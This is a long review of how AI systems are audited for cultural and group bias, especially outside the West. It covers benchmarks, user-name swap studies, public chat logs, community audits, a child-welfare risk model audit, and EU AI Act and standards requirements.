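Adding questions about more countries can make a benchmark look more diverse than it is. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. They found that 362 (8.4%) were about the Global South. But 117 of these ask when Colombian towns were founded, and all of them trace back to one contributor. Without the 128 questions about Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

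Zahra and colleagues also gave each question 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the six dimensions of a rubric, so the worst possible total was 12. A question got points for demanding a single indisputable answer, for example, or for excluding knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 points. The researchers then wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western science, and these averaged 0.64.

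This gap of 1.14 points is much weaker evidence than it seems, because 1.00 of those points comes from one dimension, whether the answer depends on English-language archives. Every SimpleQA question got 1 point on it and every alternative question got 0. On the other five dimensions combined, the SimpleQA questions averaged 0.78 and the alternative questions averaged 0.64.

The ratings were also unreliable. Two people scored 52 of the SimpleQA questions separately. Even after they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was worse than chance on two of the six dimensions, including whether a question ignores the Global South or views it through a colonial lens. One of the worst-rated questions was about when a Pakistani politician became Speaker of the National Assembly. A Pakistani user might reasonably expect a chatbot to know that, and the written record is a good place to check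 it. The Colombian finding is much more useful to an auditor because it depends on a simple count.

### Do models really have Western values?

One reason for building local benchmarks is the finding that models' values resemble those of Western populations. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested how reliable that finding is. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust, then placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which compares the values of different countries.

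Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all in the half associated with self-expression. Their average position was close to where an earlier study had placed OpenAI's models, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The position of any single model was much less certain. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ₁ + σ₂) ÷ σ₃

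Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ₂ is the standard deviation when they reword it, and σ₃ is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. If these are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question (42%) for which the researchers could calculate it. Changing the tone of the instructions moved the model Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

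The earlier study attributed the Western position to the models' training data. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this is the whole explanation, because three Chinese Qwen models were in the same half of the map as the American ones. A model with extra training on Arabic text refused to answer the question about national pride, so they couldn't place it on the map. They think the result comes more from the survey, which asks ten questions in English and reduces a model's values to two dimensions.

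The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers didn't ask the Qwen models anything in Chinese or examine how much Western text the models were trained on. The noise-to-signal ratio also measures only how well the survey distinguishes the models from one another. If all the models leaned Western to the same degree, they would differ little and the ratio would be high despite the lean. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another, but weaker reason to doubt that models lean Western in general.

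Local fairness tests can be just as sensitive to wording. When Gomes and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. In Bangla, GPT-4.1-mini was clearly more biased than Gemini 2.5 Flash with one version, but the two were nearly level at 0.14 with another. The scores always leaned towards the stereotype, so the benchmark is better at detecting bias than at ranking models.

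### What local benchmarks fix and what they leave

Local benchmarks fix some of the problems with American ones. They let an auditor test a model in the language people use, on stereotypes that exist where they live, and with categories such as caste or home region. This can change the result considerably. Qwen3-8B's bias score in English was 0.29 on the new Bangladeshi questions but only 0.11 on those adapted from BBQ. In Korea, too, models showed the most bias on the newly written ambiguous questions. The new and adapted questions cover different subjects, so the comparisons aren't exact, but an auditor who merely translated BBQ would probably underestimate the bias.

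Differences within a country are harder to capture. Suppose a prejudice is common in one Korean province with a fifth of the population and unknown elsewhere. In a representative survey of 100 people, about 80 would say that no such stereotype exists, so KoBBQ's rules would exclude it. BanglaBBQ covers only standard written Bangla, leaving out regional varieties such as Sylheti, and its annotators were mostly aged 20 to 25. Its new questions each compare people on only one characteristic, so they can't detect a bias that affects only, say, divorced women from a particular district.

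The questions are also fixed, and once they are public, developers can train models on them. Ousidhoum and colleagues emphasized the results on their new data because some models might have learned from the original BLEnD, which had been public since 2024. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't check them for mistakes like the Icelandic turkey.

Local benchmarks also go out of date. Gomes and colleagues point out that political attitudes in Bangladesh can shift quickly, as they did after the change of government in 2024. Updating a benchmark properly takes a lot of work. Jin and colleagues surveyed people about 290 stereotypes, so asking 100 people about each one again would take 29,000 answers. A small team might manage this once but is unlikely to do it every year.

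The biggest uncertainty is whether the scores predict harm. Gomes and colleagues warn that BanglaBBQ doesn't measure bias in open-ended answers or real applications, and that a low score doesn't prove a model is unbiased. An auditor could test this by giving several models pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's home district in Bangladesh. If the models with the most regional bias on BanglaBBQ also rejected the most applicants from stereotyped districts, an employer could treat a high score as a warning. If they didn't, the benchmark would still show that a model had learned local prejudices, but not whether they would affect its hiring decisions.

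## Can auditors learn from real users instead of a benchmark?

Benchmark writers have to guess what users will ask and where a system will fail them. Auditors can avoid some of this guesswork by sampling real conversations with a system, or by asking users and communities to look for failures themselves.

### Swapping the user's name

Most fairness research concerns people whom a system judges, such as job applicants. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead studied fairness towards the chatbot's user. People may ask a chatbot to improve their own CV more often than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time of the study it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

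They tested six OpenAI models in six steps.

1. They collected 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. They kept only the first message of each chat, because a different answer to it might have changed what the user wrote next.
2. A language model sorted requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter. Only about 30% of requests fitted one of these tasks, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all requests.
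3. Each chatbot answered the same request several times, as if users with different names had sent it. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people.
4. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared pairs of answers. For a woman's name and a man's name, it decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer the stereotype would give to the woman.
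5. The researchers subtracted the apparent stereotypes that chance alone would produce.
6. People rated a small sample of pairs, so that the researchers could check the judge.

The researchers didn't show GPT-4o which name had led to which answer. When they included the names, it labelled almost every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the names.

The fifth step is necessary because a chatbot can answer the same request differently even when the name stays the same. The researchers therefore calculated

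net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One user asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education projects and the man gets engineering ones, which fits the stereotype. Another 25% reverse it, so the net rate is 0. If the chatbot instead chose education for 70% of women and 40% of men, 42% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 12% would reverse it, for a net rate of 30%.

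To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal details from the requests and used GPT-4o for most of the reading. They published only overall statistics and short, generic descriptions of the private chats. The examples in the paper and those the human raters saw came from two public collections of conversations.

Outsiders therefore can't repeat the study on the same chats. They can copy the method, because OpenAI published the instructions that pass a user's profile to the model, but they couldn't fully reproduce the memory feature. That matters because, in GPT-4o mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from a profile.

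### What the name test found

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random requests, but it varied widely between tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, more than 20 times its average. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, seems to have reduced the rates a lot. The researchers also tested four models before this stage, when their rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher.

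Racial stereotypes were generally less common than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in the quality of answers, including their accuracy.

All six models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI still included a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

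The low rates for race also depend on a judge that was less reliable for race than for gender. The table shows how closely two models' ratings correlated with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Names compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.69 |

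Eloundou and colleagues concluded that judges from other companies weren't substantially better, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation was twice as high. Each check used only about 50 pairs, so some of this difference may be due to chance. Still, a low rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users means little if the judge often disagrees with people about what counts as one.

### Names outside the United States

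The study covered only English requests, and its names came largely from American sources. Its single "Asian" group had the same weakness as the one in New York's hiring audits. The study also used only first names, although in India a surname is often a better clue to caste.

Swapping names can't detect every kind of unequal treatment either. If someone writes in Nigerian English, the wording stays the same under both names, so the test can't show whether the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write that way. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

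*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Chile, where a surname can signal social class. The researchers wrote requests for advice in Spanish and sent them to three models under 118 names, half with high-status surnames and half with low-status ones. They also tested men's and women's names separately. Across all nine subject areas, most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest differences were in advice about work.

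GPT-4o mini's work advice was 0.48 standard deviations more positive in tone for people with high-status surnames. An automated judge also rated that advice as slightly more helpful. Qwen-2.5's advice was instead 0.37 standard deviations more positive in tone for people with low-status surnames. Qwen-3.6, a newer model, showed no significant difference in tone. An auditor who tested only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

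These results are tentative. The researchers didn't correct for testing many combinations of models, subjects and measures, so some differences could be due to chance. They also wrote the requests themselves instead of using real ones.

### Stress tests and prevalence estimates

An auditor can measure how badly a chatbot behaves under pressure or how often its users encounter bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports both for political bias.

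For the stress test, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions in US English on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for problems such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal ones increased it the most.

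OpenAI also applied the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT responses, and estimated that less than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. This is a prevalence estimate, and it depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers. If bias occurs only in answers to charged political questions,

prevalence = share of responses that answer such questions × share of those answers that are biased

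If answers to such questions make up 0.05% of responses and 15% of them are biased, the prevalence of bias is 0.05% × 15% = 0.0075%. That is below OpenAI's figure, despite the 15% rate on charged questions. If an election made these questions ten times as common, the prevalence would rise to 0.075% without any change in the model.

A stress test is better for comparing models because every model gets the same questions. It can't show how common a problem is, since its questions are deliberately difficult. A prevalence estimate shows how common the problem is overall, but it can hide a severe problem in a small community.

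For example, suppose a chatbot gives 10 million responses, of which 4,000 answer questions from a small religious minority about its own political situation. If 800 of those answers are biased and no other responses are, the bias rate is 20% for the community but only 0.008% overall. A random sample of 30,000 responses would include about 12 of the community's answers, two or three of them biased. An auditor could easily dismiss those as stray errors. A separate sample of several hundred responses to the community would reveal the problem, but only if the auditor knew to check this group and could identify its conversations.

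OpenAI didn't publish the sample size behind its prevalence estimate or break the estimate down by language, country or type of question. It said early results suggested that the same main kinds of bias occur in other regions. Even if they do, the rates could differ, and a grader developed on topics from American party platforms might not detect a loaded phrase about Tamil politics in Sri Lanka.

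In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again separated the two kinds of measurement. It tested the model on challenging prompts, then estimated rates on data resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. But these tests measured prohibited content, such as harassment and extremism, rather than bias.

### Public chat logs

Researchers without access to a company's chats can use public ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, created the WildChat collection by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations.

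The users in these logs are anonymous, and heavy users seem to be overrepresented, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The logs do include each user's country and a scrambled version of their IP address, so an auditor could compare countries but not castes or religions.

Even linking conversations to individual users is difficult. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 677,000 conversations because they probably came from shared networks. It also left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the automated or other non-conversational activity in later data.

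Researchers often discard much of WildChat's cultural variety too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 conversations but kept only the 478,498 in English, excluding 54%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable social behaviour, also uses only English conversations and warns that its labels may not apply to other languages or cultures. It uses a version of WildChat that leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which is a reasonable precaution, but an auditor looking for slurs would want to read those conversations.

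### Finding penalised groups without recording identity

A company can sometimes find unfair treatment in its usage data without knowing who its users are. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues audited a model that Twitter used to detect mildly abusive English posts. Twitter left these posts up but stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow their author.

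The researchers, who worked at Twitter, started with posts that human annotators had already labelled. They picked out the false positives, posts that the model treated as abusive but the annotators didn't. They trained a second, simpler model to predict from a post's words whether it was a false positive. This second model gave each of 6,313 words a weight, and the researchers read through the 350 words with the highest weights.

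The list included "gay", "Muslim", "Jewish" and "deaf", and slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed. It also included words people use to object to abuse, such as "racist", and place names such as Ethiopia and Palestine. The researchers didn't have to decide in advance which groups to check or guess anyone's identity.

But the method only finds words, and a post containing "Muslim" may be about Muslims but written by someone who isn't one. The list also included "white", "man" and "Republican", so the researchers still had to decide which words pointed to a marginalised group.

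To measure how serious the problem was for each word, they estimated the chance that the model would rate a random abusive post without the word as more abusive than a random harmless post with it. For a perfect model, this chance would be 1. At 0.8, the model would rate the harmless post as more abusive in a fifth of comparisons.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by retraining the model with about 46,000 more posts, most of them harmless, that contained the penalised words. The gap between the best and worst words on this measure shrank from 0.32 to 0.26, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

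The audit was also likely to miss small communities. Most English-language Twitter users were American or British, and the researchers ignored any word that appeared in fewer than one in 5,000 of the labelled posts. A term used only by a small caste or ethnic group could easily fall below that threshold. If most annotators mistook a reclaimed slur for abuse, the audit would mark the model correct for making the same mistake.

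### Asking users about their problems

Chat logs and other usage data leave out people who have given up on a product, or on using it in their own language. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. About 83% had a primary language other than English, and 89.5% of those, or about 60 people, said they switched to another language, usually English, when using AI. Most did so because they expected better answers.

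The respondents also described failures that a benchmark writer in another country probably wouldn't think of. One asked in Kajkavian, a regional variety of Croatian, whether tram 11 was running, using the tram's local nickname. The chatbot couldn't answer, although the same person got correct answers when asking in English about a Toronto transit line by several of its nicknames. An Egyptian respondent asked about the average cost of a wedding and got figures that didn't match local prices.

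In the survey, 63% of respondents said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. These percentages are a poor guide to users in general because Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, and half of them worked in technology or engineering. Most were fluent in English, and 85% used AI at least daily, so the survey probably missed many of the people whom chatbots serve worst. The survey also had no question about which chatbots respondents used.

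Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing products lack cultural awareness. It reported that 67% of respondents moderately or strongly agreed that AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but that figure counts everyone who chose 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale. The individual examples are more useful to an auditor than the percentages, because anyone can try the same questions on a current chatbot.

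### Asking communities to audit

Another approach is to ask members of the public to judge a system that affects other people too. For *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 people online to review 13 uses of AI by public bodies, such as ranking applicants for public housing. Each participant read descriptions of up to three systems rather than testing them, then rated the risk of a mistake and chose from a list the groups that each system might harm.

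In 81.5% of responses, the participant chose at least one group that the researchers had also identified as at risk. On average, however, participants chose only about 52% of the groups the researchers expected. They chose race or ethnicity at least 86% of the time when it was relevant, but gender only 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%.

Pooling people's answers could fill some of these gaps. If ten people each had an independent 29% chance of mentioning parents, the chance that at least one of them did would be 97%. The actual benefit would be smaller, because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. A majority vote would usually leave parents out.

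The study is weak evidence that communities find what experts miss, because the researchers scored participants' answers against their own lists. They counted any group they hadn't expected as a false positive, even though the participant might have noticed a real risk. The participants also weren't necessarily people these systems affect. Before starting, they saw example answers from a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards the same concerns.

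People can also approve of a stereotype because they share it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They searched for situations in which the groups behaved differently and found 506. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which case in each pair more urgently deserved review.

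In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, but another found it realistic. Participants prioritized cases with high stakes and cases in which every character from a group made the same choice, and they cared less about the size of the gap between groups. A public vote could therefore help an auditor decide what to investigate first, but it could also push a widely believed stereotype about a minority to the bottom of the list.

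### Getting a company to act

Companies have difficulty recruiting the right people to test their products. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had asked users to look for harmful behaviour in their products. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. One practitioner, at an American company with few Asian employees, struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to check labels for the sea between their countries, which has a disputed name.

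All 12 practitioners paid the users who helped them. This was fairly simple when the company set a specific task, but five didn't know how to pay people who explored a product freely and discussed what they found. One hoped that people would volunteer, as they do for Wikipedia. That might attract people a company couldn't otherwise reach, but the people a product serves badly would then be helping to improve it for free.

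The findings are also hard to quantify. A majority vote can erase a minority's objection, and some practitioners said that a lone dissenter's report may be the most useful. Managers still tend to want percentages. When one practitioner couldn't say what share of users thought a product's recommendations were bad, a manager called the practitioner's more complicated account "distracting and counterproductive".

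An auditor can sometimes run a test to measure the problem behind a complaint. For example, after hearing about the Egyptian wedding, an auditor could ask a chatbot 200 questions about prices in Egypt and 200 about prices in Canada, then have local people check the answers. This would show whether the complaint was part of a pattern, and the auditor could repeat the test after an update.

The company still has to agree to fix the problem. Six of the practitioners worried that working with users could damage their company's reputation. One said some users had looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Eight said companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. According to one, a complaint from a large group of researchers at a major American institute would come before the same complaint from one user at a community college.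 Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such attitudes are, but users outside a company's main market have good reason to worry about them.

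## Who audits systems outside the West, and who can require it?

Anyone with an internet connection can use Google Search or YouTube, so a researcher in Lagos can audit them about as easily as one in Boston. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed audits of such platforms partly for this reason. Its title uses psychology's acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If most of the audits concern a few Western countries, lack of access can't be the reason.

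One review found 176 peer-reviewed audits published by the end of 2024. Of these, 100 covered the United States, 24 Germany, 10 the United Kingdom and no more than four India. The audits were distributed even more unevenly across languages.

| Language | Speakers worldwide | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 132 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1.1 billion | 5 |
| Hindi | 609 million | 0 |
| Spanish | 559 million | 5 |
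| French | 310 million | 7 |

Some audits mixed several unnamed languages, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

Only 46 of the audits examined how a platform treated or portrayed particular groups of people. Of these, 38 looked at gender, 17 at age, 17 at race, and three at religion. Urman and colleagues listed every characteristic the audits studied, and the list doesn't include caste.

The location of the auditors explains part of this, since 96 of the audits had an author at an American institution. But researchers don't always study the country they work in. Swiss institutions contributed to 15 audits, none of them about Switzerland, and seven audits covered Russia, though none had an author based there. The review relied on a search in English, but a check in six other languages found no further audits of this kind, so the review probably missed little academic work. It did leave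 out reports by journalists and campaign groups.

Urman and colleagues also cite an earlier study of papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. In that study, 84% of the papers focused on Western samples and 65% of the authors worked at Western institutions. These figures describe fairness research in general, but other writers have since quoted them as findings about platform audits.

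### Few audits, many systems

Government systems are harder to audit than search engines because outsiders usually can't log in and try them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) looked for published audits and assessments of systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, counting only work by contractors or independent outsiders. It found fewer than 20 cases in ten years, or roughly 10 to 15 by the strictest definition. Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms, used in areas such as welfare, health and policing.

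Dividing one number by the other would be misleading because nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still in use, and several of the audits, including three of face and speech services on Indian users, tested commercial products instead of government systems. The count is also incomplete, since it omits the audit that used photographs of cricketers from South Asia and the West Indies. But a few missing studies wouldn't change the overall picture. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

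Local auditors may also look for different things. LibTech India, a research group, analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the national rural employment scheme and broke down the delays and rejections by caste. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases. It couldn't get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

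### A model that scored 3.9 million children

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's most detailed case is a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The institution that had funded the model prompted the auditing firm Eticas to examine it in 2019 and 2020. The model combined 280 variables from seven official sources, including census, school and criminal records, and had data on 3.9 million children. Every month it produced lists for child protection offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who had the highest scores.

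The first problem was what the model predicted. Officials described its output as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but no database records such violations directly. The developers tried five substitutes and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, for instance because it is full or the agency never hears about them. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases.

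The second problem was how the developers reported accuracy. They gave an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was separated higher than a randomly chosen child who wasn't 94% of the time. But caseworkers need to know how well the model works at the threshold they use, and there it missed 27% of the children who were later separated.

Separation was also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. If a model with these rates scores a million children, about 3,000 of them will be separated, and the model will flag 2,190 of those. But it will flag 50,000 children in total, so only about 4% of the children it flags will be separated. Some of the others may still need help, but a caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure would probably expect the alerts to be far more reliable.

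The auditors then found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the databases probably missed much of what was happening to them. A low score could mean either that a child was safe or that the state knew little about the child.

Indigenous children were rated high-risk about 1.3 times as often as other children, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Other variables evidently carried some of the same information. Leaving out indigenous status also made the difference in ratings harder to monitor, so the auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

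The auditors also found that scores were higher where parents had less education and the municipality's average income was lower. Eticas concluded that the model largely detected poverty, a problem it had publicly warned about when the government announced the system. The paper gives no figures for the size of this effect. Poor children might actually be in more danger, in which case a higher score could be correct. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of harm that doesn't depend on which families the agency already watches, which the agency didn't have.

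The strongest evidence of bad design does not depend on such a measure. The developers trained and tested the model without children aged 16 and 17 or children whose parents they had no information about, but the government scored both groups every month.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The 2026 paper doesn't name the country because of confidentiality, so nobody else can check the findings or find out whether the government acted on them. Eticas assumes the system is still running.

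### Money, access and publication

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits of AI systems outside the West are rare because nobody pays for them, not because nobody knows how to do them. Their evidence is largely Eticas's own work, including 13 short assessments of systems in Africa and Asia for a German development agency. Small teams did this work on modest budgets, using published methods, and found something to fix every time. They think more people would learn to audit if there were steady paid work, but they know of no major funder of AI in poorer countries that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

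They therefore want development banks and foundations to write evaluation into their grants and loans, and to secure publication rights before anyone knows the results. The case for publication is strong. Eticas, which audited the child-welfare model, also audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, and the Inter-American Development Bank published that report in 2021. The report warned that the system's alerts were much less reliable for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts about men were correct, compared with 39% of those about women, and the system also missed a larger share of the women who died. Hospitals can act on these findings because they are public, whereas the people affected by the child-welfare model don't know it was audited.

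The argument about funding is weaker. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors, so both would gain if funders had to pay for more audits. The paper discloses this. Eticas had already carried out several hundred audits and assessments, and the paper says this experience kept its costs low. The projects show what an experienced firm can do with a funder's support, but not that a new team in Accra or Dhaka could do the same.

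Money also wouldn't have solved the problem in two of the paper's cases. Amnesty International had no access to the system in Telangana despite its resources, and the child-welfare auditors had money and access but no right to publish.

### Tools that work in one language

Even a well-funded auditor would need suitable tools. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of more than 400 audit tools, reports that most tools concentrate on evaluating a system and give little help with discovering harms, communicating results or campaigning for change. The evaluation tools are often "monolingual and decontextualized", so they can miss how a model behaves in real use. When the research team built its own tests in six languages, models' performance varied considerably from one language to another.

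An auditor can't fill the gap with existing multilingual tests alone. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues examined 51 benchmarks that together cover 219 languages. Of the individual language versions of these datasets, 56% were translated from English and 36% were written in the language itself. For 82 of the languages, only one benchmark existed, so an auditor couldn't check a surprising result against a second test.

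The available tests also rarely cover subjects that matter to fairness auditors, such as safety and toxic output. These subjects accounted for about 1% of the tests for the languages with the least data, compared with 7% for the languages with the most. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks reported who their annotators were. Uppadhyay and colleagues used a language model to extract most of this information from the benchmarks' papers, then checked it by hand.

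### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Under Article 10, the data that providers use to train and test such a system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company that sells a hiring tool in Poland would therefore find it hard to justify testing it only on Americans. But the article doesn't list the groups to compare or set a limit on the gap between them.

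The Act also requires post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and report risks to the provider. This could reveal drift that a single audit misses.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026, because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

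| Type of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Full compliance by August 2, 2030 |

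The third row leaves a large gap. If an employer starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and its provider never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it, even if drift makes the tool unfair.

The regulation also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Providers can then adapt their monitoring to their own products, but regulators may find it harder to compare the results.

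The same regulation makes it easier for companies to test for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and religion, and the original Act relaxed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Deployers, and providers of other systems, may now use such data too if they can't detect or correct the bias in any other way. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they can't let other parties see it. The limit on sharing protects people who fear exposure, but it could stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor.

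Few providers will need an outside auditor, because biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves an external assessment body. The provider of a hiring tool will check its own compliance, whereas New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor. An equality agency or other public body that protects fundamental rights can still obtain the documents it needs through the authority that supervises the system.

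The EU AI Act does little for people outside the EU. It covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output someone uses there. If a European company sold a welfare tool only to the Kenyan government, for use in Kenya, the Act wouldn't require the company to show that its data suited Kenyans.

### The draft standard on bias

Companies will look to technical standards for the details that the Act leaves out. A provider that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the standard on bias, prEN 18283, as under development, and the German standards body dates the current English draft to November 2026.

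The draft standard will set out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page about the draft from the German standards body DIN. It covers bias in data, including the data used to assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. This is promising because a skewed test dataset would then count as a problem in its own right.

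However, the bias it covers includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relies heavily on that specification, a company that never thought about caste or regional accents might not have to test for them. *Standardised bias?*, an article about the role of standards bodies under the Act, questions whether those bodies have the legitimacy or ability to settle matters of fundamental rights. Which groups deserve protection is a political question, even if engineers can agree on how to calculate an error rate.

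### The New Delhi commitments

Leading international AI companies and Indian ones such as Sarvam have also endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. One commitment is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", so that systems work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as Uppadhyay and colleagues quote it. The other is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI.

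Both commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment on multilingual evaluation clear but nonbinding, and credit years of research and advocacy for its adoption. Campaigners can cite it when they press companies to act, but a user who gets worse answers in Tamil can't sue a company for breaking it.

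A company could also keep the promise by testing only language skills and local knowledge, without testing for discrimination. The commitment on usage data is meant mainly to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Even if the aggregated figures showed how many people in India use a chatbot for job applications, they probably wouldn't show whose applications it made worse.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

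Even a binding rule would have to specify who does the testing. Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that the provider of a general-purpose model can't guarantee fairness in advance, because it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. They point out that early drafts of the AI Act required representative data, while the final version requires only "sufficiently representative" data. Even that standard is hard to judge without knowing the setting.

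Making a model less biased for one purpose can make it worse for another. Some old American property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living on the property. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding those clauses.

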